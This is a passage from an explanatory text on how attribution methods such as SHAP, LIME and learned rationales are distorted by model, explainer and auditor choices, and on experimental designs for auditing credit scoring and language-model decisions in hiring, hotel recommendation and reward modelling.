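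Kim and colleagues warn that the p-values are most informative when the surrogate fits well. It fitted poorly for the robot arm, where a linear regression on the five selected features achieved only 43–49% of the original model's R². Using all eight features raised this to only 45–51%, so the poor fit came mainly from using a linear model rather than from selecting five features.

They suggest adding simple interactions in future work. For exclusive-or, adding the product of the two bits would let the surrogate reproduce the model exactly. The errors would then all be zero, leaving no uncertainty for a p-value to measure.

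## How do choices by the model, the explainer and the auditor distort attributions?

Selective inference corrects p-values for an analyst's choice of which features to test, but not for earlier choices. A learning algorithm selects which features to split on, some explanation methods select which words to show, and people choose the cases and define the features.

### Trees prefer features with many possible splits

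A decision tree chooses each split by trying every cutpoint of every candidate feature and keeping the best one. A yes-or-no feature such as home ownership has one cutpoint. A feature with four unordered categories has seven, because there are seven ways to divide four categories into two groups, and a feature with twenty categories has 524,287. If 120 applicants each have a different application number, the application number has 119 cutpoints.

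A feature with more possible splits has more chances to fit noise. Suppose no feature has any relation to repayment. In a large sample, the single split on home ownership has a 5% chance of looking significant at the 5% level. For a feature with four equally common categories, the best of the seven possible splits has about a 21% chance. The tree therefore tends to choose the feature with more categories. Unlike the first-split advantage in boosting, this bias doesn't require the features to be correlated.

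Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 120 cases with one continuous feature and four categorical ones, which had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. Even when no feature was related to the outcome, the forests split more often on features with many categories. Impurity importance, which adds up how well a feature's splits separate the outcomes, was even more biased. Permutation importance correctly averaged about zero for every feature, but it varied most for the feature with 20 categories, which could therefore rank first in a single dataset by chance.

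They then made the outcome depend only on the two-category feature. The table shows how often that feature had the highest permutation importance in 1,000 simulated datasets.

| Chance of the outcome in each category | Standard forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

Picking one of the five features at random would succeed 20% of the time, so the standard forest's ranking was useless for the weakest effect. The corrected forest chooses the feature for each split with a significance test that accounts for the number of categories. It also trains each tree on a random subset of the cases, with no case repeated. The standard method draws cases with replacement, so some appear two or three times, and these repeats exaggerate accidental patterns, especially in features with many categories.

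SHAP scores can inherit the bias, because they explain a forest that has already made these splits. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) found that SHAP gave credit to the passenger ID number in data on the Titanic. The paper argues that an uninformative feature should get zero, but zero would misdescribe the model, because the forest does split on the ID number. The score is misleading only as evidence about who survived.

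*A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) found in simulations that SHAP's bias increased with tree depth, and suggests using out-of-bag cases, which were not used to train a given tree. In the Titanic data, this alone did not remove the spurious credit given to the ID number, because splits on it also change the predictions for out-of-bag passengers. The credit disappeared only when each out-of-bag SHAP value was also multiplied by the passenger's actual outcome before averaging. A useless feature raises and lowers the predictions for these passengers regardless of who survived, so the products tend to cancel.

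Later corrections have had mixed results. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, simulated 2,000 cases with 50 features, of which only five, all with few categories, were informative. They measured how often a random informative feature scored higher than a random uninformative one. For ordinary SHAP, the figure was 0.82. One correction that Loecher published in 2024, based on out-of-bag cases, raised it to 0.85, while another, which shrinks scores that held-out data don't support, lowered it to 0.79. Zhu and colleagues' own method scored 0.83. It adds two imaginary cases with unknown outcomes to the trees and takes the smallest SHAP score that any values of those outcomes could produce, which penalises features whose credit comes from small groups of cases. These averages come from only five repetitions, so the smaller differences may be due to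 chance.

*The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) describes a faster remedy for impurity importance, a version that is unbiased with respect to the number of categories and takes almost no longer to compute than the original.

Correlation can make the bias worse. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) found that strong correlation led both impurity importance and SHAP to rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in simulations where the relevant features explained only 10% of the outcome's variance. When they explained 40%, both methods ranked the features correctly. A likely reason is that correlated features have nearly the same splits, so they have fewer separate chances to fit noise than the same number of independent features.

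To check for this bias, an analyst can add a shuffled copy of each suspect feature and retrain the model. The copy has the same number of cutpoints but no relation to the outcome. If the original does not score clearly higher than the copy over several shuffles, its credit may come from its many cutpoints. This check helps test whether a feature is related to the outcome in the world, but a model can use a feature that is not. If a deployed forest refused someone partly because of their application number, the uncorrected SHAP score would reveal a serious defect that a corrected score could hide.

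### Explanations that signal the answer

Some methods train two networks together. A selector reads the whole input and picks a few words or pixels, called a rationale, and a predictor predicts the outcome from the rationale alone. The selector's choice can itself carry information, so the rationale may not be enough to justify the predictor's answer even when the predictor is accurate.

Suppose every hotel review contains the words "the" and "room". The selector shows the predictor only "the" when the review is positive and only "room" when it is negative. The predictor learns this code and is always right, although neither word has anything to do with the guest's opinion.

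Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an extreme case of this in a method called L2X. They applied it to MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and let it select one pixel per image. Its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits correctly, even though one pixel can't show which digit an image contains. L2X can encode the digit in the position of the pixel it selects, because there are 784 positions and only ten digits. They prove that when the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, a method that rewards accuracy and penalises long selections does best by selecting at most one feature.

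They propose a check called EVAL-X, which trains a separate predictor on randomly chosen features, so the choice of features can't carry information about the answer. Given the single pixels that L2X selected, this predictor was right 11.4% of the time, little better than guessing. A new predictor trained on the selected pixels would not reveal the problem, because it could learn the same code.

Their own method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random selections, so the selector can't establish a code with it. REAL-X scored 86.7% under EVAL-X, but this comparison favours it because both train their predictors in the same way. Independent evidence comes from two radiologists, who ranked the selections that four methods made on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other three averaged between 2.29 and 3.57.

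A selector can also leave out a feature that the outcome depends on. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has abnormal troponin, a heart scan helps predict the risk of death. If troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector that shows the predictor the scan in the first case and the X-ray in the second reveals the troponin result without listing it. In three simulated datasets where one feature similarly determines which others are useful, L2X selected that feature between 24% and 62% of the time, while REAL-X always selected it.

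Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* how the code can develop even if the data contain no misleading patterns. In the hotel example, suppose an untrained selector happens to show "the" for 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones. Among the selected words, "the" now indicates a positive review. The predictor learns this, which rewards the selector for showing "the" even more often when a review is positive. In a beer-review example that they admit is cherry-picked, the selector chose a full stop as the rationale for a positive verdict on the beer's appearance.

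They offer two kinds of evidence that such correlations occur in practice. In one experiment, the selector picked fragments making up about 10% of each beer review, without trying to predict the outcome, and they trained a predictor on these fragments. This predictor classified about 95% of the training fragments correctly, while a predictor trained on full reviews classified about 58% of similar fragments correctly. However, the first predictor did not generalise well to new reviews, so it may just have memorised the training fragments.

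In a second, more direct test, Liu and colleagues trained a third network, the attacker, to select words from each review that would lead the predictor to the opposite verdict. If the predictor treats "the" as positive, the attacker can make it call a negative review positive by selecting "the". These attacks had a high success rate against the standard method. Their remedy was to train the predictor to be undecided about whatever the attacker selects, which reduced the success rate to about 50%. That reduction is partly a direct result of the training, so it isn't strong evidence that the rationales improved.

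Better evidence comes from comparing the rationales with words that people had marked as reasons. Liu and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected words that people had marked) and recall (the share of marked words that the method selected). In nine comparisons on beer reviews, their remedy raised the standard method's F1 by 0.9 to 9.0 points out of 100. On hotel reviews, the largest gain was 13.6 points, from 33.5 to 47.1. Each of these comparisons used a single random seed.

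A rationale's agreement with people still doesn't show how the whole system reached its decision. The rationale accurately identifies the predictor's input, since the predictor received only the selected words. But if the selector's choice of words encoded the decision, then the selector made that decision using the entire review.

### Selecting cases can create correlation

Selection linked the word "the" to positive reviews, although the two were unrelated in the original data. Choosing which cases to study can likewise link model inputs that were otherwise unrelated.

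Suppose a lender gives each applicant a credit history score A and an interview score B. The scores are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Applicants whose scores add up to more than 1 go on to a second stage. Among these applicants, someone with a history score of 0.3 must have an interview score above 0.7, while someone with a history score of 0.9 needs only 0.1. The correlation between the scores is therefore negative:

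$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)} = \frac{-1/36}{1/18} = -\frac12$$

This is another case of collider bias, because both scores affect whether an applicant passes.

Now suppose that the second-stage model uses only the history score, so f = A, and we want to explain its output for an applicant who scored 0.9 on both. The Shapley values depend on the background data:

| Background data and replacement | Credit history | Interview |
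|---|---|---|
| All applicants, marginal or conditional | 0.40 | 0 |
| Applicants who passed, marginal | 0.23 | 0 |
| Applicants who passed, conditional | 0.29 | −0.06 |

In the last row, the excellent interview score has a negative attribution, even though the model does not use it. Applicants who passed have an average history score of 0.67. Among those with an interview score of 0.9, the average is 0.55, because applicants with strong interviews could pass with weaker histories. Learning the interview score therefore lowers the expected output.

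Marginal replacement correctly gives the interview zero attribution, but it brings back the extrapolation problem because it can create applicants who could not have reached the second stage. For someone with a history score of 0.3, drawing the interview score from applicants who passed gives a total below the cutoff of 1 in 49% of cases.

The selection can also distort the model itself. Suppose repayment depends only on the interview, but the lender did not keep interview scores and has repayment records only for applicants who passed. An applicant who passed with a history score of A has an expected interview score of 1 − A/2, so a model trained on these records will learn that better credit histories go with worse repayment. If its output is an estimate of the interview score, a history score of 0.9 gets an attribution of about −0.12. This is correct for the model, and even for the applicants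 who passed, but wrong for applicants in general, among whom credit history has no relation to repayment. Training on more records from applicants who passed would only make the model's estimate of this misleading pattern more precise.

If the lender had kept the interview scores, a model also trained on them could learn to rely on them alone. Recording everything the first stage used is therefore important.

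An auditor can introduce the same bias by studying only refusals, because the correlation is also −0.5 among applicants whose scores add up to less than 1. To check whether selection created a correlation, the auditor can compare the correlation among the selected cases with the correlation among all applicants. The auditor can then recompute the attributions with all applicants as the background data. Recomputing them doesn't correct a model trained on the outcomes of selected applicants. To test such a model, the lender needs repayment records for some applicants it would normally have refused, for example from a small random sample that it accepted anyway.

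### Omitting and merging features

An attribution also depends on which features the auditor lists. In the credit model from the first section, the applicant with a low income and a missed payment had a score of 30, and income received −17.5. Suppose an auditor leaves the missed payment off the list. If the program keeps the applicant's actual payment record throughout, learning about the low income lowers the expected score from 50 to 30, so income gets −20. If the program draws the payment record from the background data, the expected score falls from 60 to 45, so income gets −15.

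All three calculations use the same model. The auditor can detect the omission by checking where the calculation starts and finishes. It should start at the average output of 60 and finish at the applicant's score of 30. Keeping the payment record fixed makes it start at 50 instead, and drawing the record from the background data makes it finish at 45.

If the lender omits a feature from training, it gets a different model, in which correlated features can substitute for the missing one. Suppose the outcome is X₁ + X₂, where the features are standard normal with correlation 0.9. Without X₂, the best model is 1.9X₁. At (1, 1), the marginal score of X₁ rises from 1 to 1.9. The new score is correct for the new model but overstates X₁'s contribution to the outcome.

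Merging categories can hide a difference completely. Suppose equal numbers of applicants come from three regions, and a model gives the regions 60, 40 and 50 points respectively. The average is 50, so coming from the second region has an attribution of −10. If an auditor merges the first two regions and represents the merged group by their average, every region gets 50 points and the attribution becomes zero. If the lender retrains the model on the merged regions, zero may be accurate, because the new model can't distinguish the first two. But zero would be wrong for a deployed model that still receives all three regions separately.

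Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested both situations on survey data from Virginia. In some experiments they retrained a boosted-tree model on the changed features, while in others they kept the trained model fixed and changed only the inputs to the explanation. In a fixed model that predicted whether people had public health insurance, merging the categories White and Black reduced the importance of race to nearly zero.

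They also checked whether each explanation still added up to the class the model had originally predicted. With merged racial categories, at least 98% did, so an auditor who relied on this check would probably miss the problem. The auditor would learn more by asking for the original categories, changing only the category in the input and seeing whether the deployed model's output changes.

### Splitting and binning features

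Splitting a feature into several columns divides its attribution among them. Suppose half of all insurance applicants smoke, and smoking lowers a model's score by 20 points. With one yes-or-no column, a smoker's attribution for smoking is −10. If the model instead has separate columns for "smoker" and "non-smoker", and subtracts 10 points for the first and adds 10 for the second, a smoker gets −5 for each column. Another feature with an attribution of −8 would then rank first, even though the two smoking columns total −10.

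Hwang and colleagues avoid this in their analysis of race by adding up the signed scores of all the race columns. Any ranking of split features needs the same step. It is also better to replace the columns together, as in the grouped Shapley calculation described earlier.

Binning replaces exact values with ranges. Suppose a model adds one point per year of age, and ages in the background data are evenly spread between 20 and 80. A 30-year-old's attribution for age is −20, because the average age is 50. If the auditor uses two bins, 20–50 and 50–80, and represents each by its midpoint, the 30-year-old counts as 35 and the attribution shrinks to −15.

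For one person in Hwang and colleagues' income data, dividing age into 12 equal ranges without changing the model reduced the size of age's SHAP score from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved age from first place to fifth. In the experiments that retrained the model, age moved by as many as 20 places for some people. The dataset has only eight original features, so the ranking must count the columns of split features separately.

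A lender could use this deliberately to hide the role of age. Hwang and colleagues showed how with an algorithm that searches for the age ranges that make age look least important. They required its explanations to match the original predictions at least as often as explanations with equal-width ranges did. With two ranges in the income data, 88.6% of the explanations matched, so more than one in ten pointed to a different decision from the model's.

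Patel (2026) shows in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that binning age in a SHAP explanation gives the same result as explaining the unchanged model's decision about a person of a different age, with the ages in the background data altered too. When age was split into three equal ranges, for example, everyone younger than 41.3 was treated as 29.2 years old.

Patel also measured how much the scores vary between runs when nothing changes. He trained a random forest on American census data and explained its predictions for 120 people. Across six ways of binning age, the typical change in age's SHAP score was 2.4 to 59 times the typical difference between two runs on the original data. For LIME, the change exceeded the difference between runs in only two of the six. Binning may still have affected LIME's scores in the other four, because Patel used the same random draws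 before and after binning, while the repeated runs used different ones.

The rankings changed much less than in Hwang and colleagues' experiments. The top three features usually stayed the same. With three equal-width ranges, however, age moved by at least one place for 80% of people under SHAP. Patel counted each original feature once, used a different model and did not search for the most misleading ranges. His results cover one model and one binned feature, so they don't show that rankings are generally safe.

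Checking only that predictions stay the same can miss the distortion. In Patel's tests, binning changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. But depending on the ranges, between 45% and 94% of people kept the same class while the change in their SHAP score for age was larger than 95% of the differences between repeated runs. An auditor can reveal the distortion by running the explanation on the values the deployed model receives, repeating it with several random seeds, and checking whether the binned scores fall outside the variation between those runs.

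The auditor should also check the explainer's default settings. LIME's standard software divides every continuous feature into four ranges unless the user turns this off. In Patel's tests, leaving this setting on discarded people's exact ages but improved the fit of LIME's simple model, raising its median R² from 0.545 to 0.623.

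## Can experiments on the system separate correlated inputs?

In a lender's files, people with high incomes usually have more savings, so it may be impossible to tell from past decisions which of the two the system relies on. An auditor who can send applications to the system can invent applicants with every combination of high and low income and high and low savings, so that the two features are uncorrelated in the test. If the high-income applications then score higher on average, income must be the reason.

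Marginal replacement is already an experiment of this kind, because it runs the model on inputs the analyst has set. But it takes the combinations of input values from the background data. An auditor who plans the combinations instead can decide which effects to measure and how precisely.

### Which combinations to test

The simplest plan changes one input at a time from a fixed starting point. In the credit model from the first section, the auditor might start with an applicant who has neither a low income nor a missed payment and scores 80. Changing only the income to low reduces the score to 60, and adding only a missed payment reduces it to 70. From these runs, the auditor would expect an applicant with both problems to score 50, but the model gives that applicant 30.

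Box (1989), in *Do Interactions Matter?*, complained that many engineers had learned to experiment by changing one factor at a time, although this method doesn't deal with interactions. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* calls it the most popular way to check how a mathematical model's conclusions depend on its inputs, and proves geometrically that it is inefficient. If ten features each range from 0 to 1 and the auditor starts with all of them at 0.5, changing one feature at a time never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the space of possible inputs, and that ball fills only 0.25% of the space's volume.

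A full factorial design tests every combination of the chosen values. In the credit model, this adds just one run, for the applicant with both low income and a missed payment. Low income lowers the score by 20 points without a missed payment and by 40 points with one. The average reduction is 30 points, and the difference between the two reductions reveals the joint penalty.

The full factorial also needs fewer runs than changing one feature at a time to reach the same precision, which matters for language models because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. With three two-valued features, it takes eight runs, and the auditor estimates each feature's effect by comparing the four runs that have one value of the feature with the four that have the other. Changing one feature at a time would take 16 runs, four at the starting point and four for each change.

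However, ten two-valued features have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. A fractional factorial design tests only some of them, chosen by a formula. For three features A, B and C, we can halve the number of runs by coding each feature's two values as −1 and +1 and testing only the combinations in which C = AB. In the table, A is a low income, B is a missed payment and C is renting a home, which the credit model does not use.

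| Low income (A) | Missed payment (B) | Rents (C = AB) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (−1) | No (−1) | Yes (+1) | 80 |
| Yes (+1) | No (−1) | No (−1) | 60 |
| No (−1) | Yes (+1) | No (−1) | 70 |
| Yes (+1) | Yes (+1) | Yes (+1) | 30 |

The renters average 55 and the others 65, and the whole difference comes from the joint penalty for income and missed payments. The auditor would wrongly conclude that renting lowers the score by 10 points.

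The other two features have the same problem. Multiplying both sides of C = AB by B gives A = BC, because B² is always 1. The runs with A = +1 are the same as the runs with BC = +1, so no analysis of these four scores can separate the effect of A from the interaction between B and C. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, from the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains this problem. A half-fraction of three features gives correct effects only if the interactions are small, which the handbook calls the "sparsity of effects" assumption. The exclusive-or of A and B breaks this assumption completely. In these four runs, it gives the same outputs as a model that checks only whether the applicant rents.

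Running the other half, where C = −AB, corrects this. In that half, the renters average 65 and the others 55, so renting seems to add 10 points. Averaging the estimates from the two halves gives the correct answer of zero. NIST describes the same step for a design with four features, where a second set of eight runs completes the full factorial.

Some fractions separate effects better than others. With four features and D = ABC, eight runs separate each feature's effect from every pairwise interaction, but they still mix some pairwise interactions with each other, such as AB with CD. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes an experiment on floor wax that varied five ingredients in eight runs instead of 32. The design separated the main effects from each other but mixed each one with one or two pairwise interactions. For example, the experimenters could not tell the effect of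 the catalyst from the interaction between two of the emulsifiers.

Industrial experimenters accept this because every run uses materials and time. An auditor who can score thousands of applications quickly has little reason to use such a small fraction. Fractions are more useful when a system takes hours per decision. An auditor who uses one should report which effects the design cannot separate.

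### An average effect depends on the mix of cases

Instead of following a formula, the auditor can draw each feature's value at random. Any correlation between features in the test is then due to chance and shrinks as the number of runs grows. Social scientists do this in conjoint experiments, which show people invented profiles, for example of political candidates, and ask them to choose one. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced the usual summary of the results, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). In the notation of *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), the effect of changing attribute j from level ℓ₀ to level ℓ is

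$$\mathrm{AMCE} = \sum_{a_{-j}} \bigl[\,\bar Y(\ell, a_{-j}) - \bar Y(\ell_0, a_{-j})\,\bigr]\,\pi(a_{-j})$$

Here a₋ⱼ is a combination of the other attributes, Ȳ is the average response to a profile, and π is the share of profiles with that combination. The bracket is the effect of the change in one kind of profile, and the sum averages it over all kinds.

The experimenter chooses π, and the choice can determine the result. Suppose feature A adds 20 points to a score when B is present and subtracts 20 when B is absent. If half the test cases have B, the average effect of A is zero. If 80% have B, it is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12 points, and if 20% have B, it is −12. The system is the same in all three experiments. An auditor who reports only the average of zero from the first would miss that A changes every score by 20 points.

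De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% of the conjoint studies they reviewed in political science journals drew every attribute uniformly, so that all combinations were equally likely. They reanalysed one of these experiments, in which 1,583 people each chose one candidate from each of ten pairs, with candidates described by 13 attributes, including gender. Two-thirds of the experiment's Republican candidates were pro-choice or neutral on abortion. They compared these candidates with 296 real Republican legislators in Congress, of whom only three were pro-choice or neutral.

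With the uniform mix, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by only 0.09 percentage points. When de la Cuesta and colleagues matched the other attributes to those of real Republican legislators, it lowered the chance by 1.98 points. With the attributes of real Democrats, it raised the chance by 5.69 points. For presidential candidates, the realistic mixes hardly changed the estimate, because an unrealistic mix distorts an average effect only if there are interactions, and gender interacted little with the other attributes.

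These figures come from simulated experiments. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a regression with all pairwise interactions to the original answers, then used it to predict the choices in an experiment with realistic profiles. They calculated their confidence intervals on the assumption that this regression is correct. They also calculated the effects directly from the coefficients of a similar regression. For congressional candidates, these estimates were in the same direction but much less precise.

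One proposed design draws the attribute of interest independently and draws all other attributes together from the real population. This is close to marginal replacement and suits an auditor who wants to know how much a feature matters for the people the system evaluates. A uniform mix is better for discovering the system's rule, because it includes enough rare combinations of attributes to measure their effects.

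### Experiments on language models' decisions

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) describes a full factorial experiment by staff at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They combined attributes such as skills, experience, price and first name into 10,800 profiles of French software developers, and paired each profile with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that Malt was using, rated the hiring probability of all 172,800 pairs on a ten-point scale. It rated each pair three times, and the ratings differed for only 2.5% of pairs.

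The table gives some of the average effects, measured against a European man with a master's degree who matches the project in every respect.

| Change to the profile | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project requires | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work for an on-site project | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of master's | −0.06 |
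| European woman's name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001 (not significant) |

A sum of separate effects of this kind explained 90% of the variance in the scores, and a random forest, which can also use interactions, explained 93%. Far fewer of the 172,800 pairs would therefore probably have been enough to give similar average effects.

Hoffmann and colleagues were also interested in interactions, which might have been mixed with other effects if they had tested only a small fraction of the attribute combinations. An Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026 points for a candidate who matched the project perfectly, but the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for candidates with Arabic names. The average effect of an Arabic name, +0.001 points, was calculated over a mix of candidates in which every attribute value is equally common. On a platform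 where most candidates match the project well, the average could be negative.

Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups. This seems too strong, since 0.071 points is about 3% of the experience penalty, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.3. Such differences would matter mainly between candidates with nearly equal scores. But demographic attributes had more influence in a preliminary test where the model ranked candidates side by side, so the scoring experiment may understate their effect on rankings.

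Many hiring studies vary only the candidate's apparent demographic group, as economists do in correspondence experiments that test employers for discrimination. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) creates four pairs of fictitious résumés for each of 6,007 real job postings. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), which makes 121,600 calls to each model, draws two candidates for a vacancy from the same distributions and changes the demographic details of one, chosen at random. Both designs change one thing at a time, but they repeat the change across many jobs and candidates, so the average effect doesn't depend on a single job or candidate. The average can still hide effects in opposite directions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender for any of the models it tested, but this result alone doesn't rule out opposing differences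 that cancel each other out.

In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) ran a conjoint experiment on twelve language models acting as travel assistants. Each model saw 3,024 sets of five invented hotels and chose one hotel from each set. Real hotels with better ratings tend to charge more, but Baig and colleagues drew rating, price, five other attributes and position in the list independently. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data.

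On average, a top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0. An environmental certificate added 11.6 points, and having many reviews added 8.3. Visible replies from management, which consultants advise hotels to write, had no detectable effect (+0.1 points).

The penalty for belonging to a chain averaged 1.8 points, but it depended on the traveller described in the prompt. It was largest for an environmentally conscious couple and disappeared for a business traveller, so a different mix of travellers would have given a different average. Being first in the list was worth about $12 per night across all the models, but roughly ten times as much for one of them.

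The models also gave reasons for their choices, and the rank correlation between the attributes they named and the measured effects ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. They rarely mentioned list position or the number of reviews, so an auditor who relied on the stated reasons would have missed the influence of both. They also cited brand more often than its small effect justified. The models tested included older ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so newer models may weigh the attributes differently.

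### Changing one attribute of a text

Each attribute in these experiments had its own slot in a template, so the experimenters could change a price without changing anything else. But changing the tone or helpfulness of free text requires rewriting the text, which usually changes other things too.

For example, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tests whether language models favour text written by language models. It replaces the summary at the top of a résumé with one written by a model and keeps the rest fixed. But the new summary may also be longer, more fluent or more confident than the old one, in which case the experiment measures the effect of all these differences together.

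*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for reward models, which score a language model's responses so that developers can train it to give better ones. An analyst may want to know whether a reward model favours a positive tone. If the negative responses also contain more typing errors, comparing the average scores of positive and negative responses mixes the effect of tone with that of the errors. Having a language model rewrite each response in the opposite tone removes that correlation, but GPT-4o, which the study used for rewriting, corrected typing errors even when told to change nothing else.

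Their solution is to rewrite twice. If y is a response with the attribute, R is the reward and Re(y, w) is a rewrite that sets the attribute to w, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\bigr) - R\bigl(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\bigr)$$

The first rewrite removes the attribute and the second restores it. If the response lacks the attribute, the method adds it first and then removes it. Both texts in the comparison have been through the rewriter, so neither has typing errors.

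To test this, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typing errors only to the reviews that did. One such review received a reward of −7.6. After GPT-4o changed the opening word and corrected the errors, the reward was −5.6. A single rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the errors, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the number of errors increased, while the estimates from a single rewrite and from a simple comparison of averages moved further from zero.

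A second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and measured the effect of a review's length, which should again be close to zero. Reviews were selected so that length and positive sentiment became increasingly correlated. This badly distorted the estimate from the simple comparison and slightly distorted the one from the single rewrite, while the estimate from the double rewrite hardly changed.

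The right answer was about zero in both tests, so a method that underestimated every effect could also have passed them. In a third test, on helpfulness, the effect was expected to be above zero. The double rewrite's estimate stayed nearly constant as helpfulness became more correlated with complexity, but nobody knows the true size of the effect.

On several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of reward models' supposed preference for long answers may come from correlations in the evaluation data. The method is also affordable, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60.

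The double rewrite is provably correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Correcting typing errors satisfies this, but one of the paper's own examples does not. A response began by listing what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do for a student. To make the tone negative, GPT-4o changed "is able to" to "is unable to", which reverses the factual claim. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the claim. RATE attributes the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to tone, although the reward model may have been responding to the claim.

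The second assumption is that the unintended changes don't interact with the attribute. Suppose a positive tone adds 3 points to a clean text but only 1 point to a text full of errors. RATE compares only texts whose errors the rewriter has removed, so its estimate is 3 even if most of the original responses were full of errors.

Better rewriting reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had two language models grade rewrites out of 10. Rewrites made with plain instructions scored about 9.4 for adding an attribute but only 8.0 to 8.4 for removing one, while those made with its own procedure scored above 9 for both. A reward model may still respond to other changes in a highly graded rewrite. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of language-model judges, allows for rewrites that pass its checks despite unintended changes. It proves that the resulting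 error is small if these changes are small compared with the intended one.

### Unrealistic, unlisted and artificial cases

Varying features independently produces some applicants who are very unlikely to exist, and the system's response to them may be as accidental as under marginal replacement. Leaving them out of the experiment brings back some of the correlation. Suppose a score starts at 80 and loses 20 points for a low income and 10 for a missed payment, with no extra penalty for having both. If the auditor drops the applications with both problems, those with a low income average 60 and the others 75, so a low income seems to lower the score by 15 points. Comparing only applications without a missed payment gives the correct 20. But if there were an extra penalty for having both, the auditor could not detect it from the remaining applications.

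An experiment also can't measure the effect of a feature that the auditor never varied, and leaving one feature fixed can hide the effect of another. Under the AND policy described earlier, a lender approves only applicants who have both a guarantor and collateral. If none of the test applicants has collateral, the guarantor will appear to make no difference. Hoffmann and colleagues kept the project's length, budget and required experience the same, so their results might differ for other projects. The order of the options is easy to overlook. If Baig and colleagues had always listed the cheapest hotel first, part of the effect of list position would have looked like an effect of price.

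Finally, a system may treat test cases differently from real ones, even when no one intends to deceive. Hoffmann and colleagues note that their profiles were more structured than typical résumés. A lender's fraud check might divert applications with strange combinations of inputs before they reach the scoring model. A lender could also do this deliberately, by detecting improbable applications and scoring them with a harmless rule.

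To guard against this, the auditor can start from real applications and change only a few values in each. The auditor can also check whether the rule found in the experiment predicts the system's past decisions, but this check is weak for the features that the experiment was supposed to separate. If income and savings have a correlation of 0.9, a rule based on income and a rule based on savings predict nearly the same decisions for most people. The auditor can distinguish the two rules mainly by looking at real applicants whose income and savings are far apart. If both features are normally distributed, about one applicant in 40 has values that differ by at least one standard deviation, or about 250 in 10,000 files.
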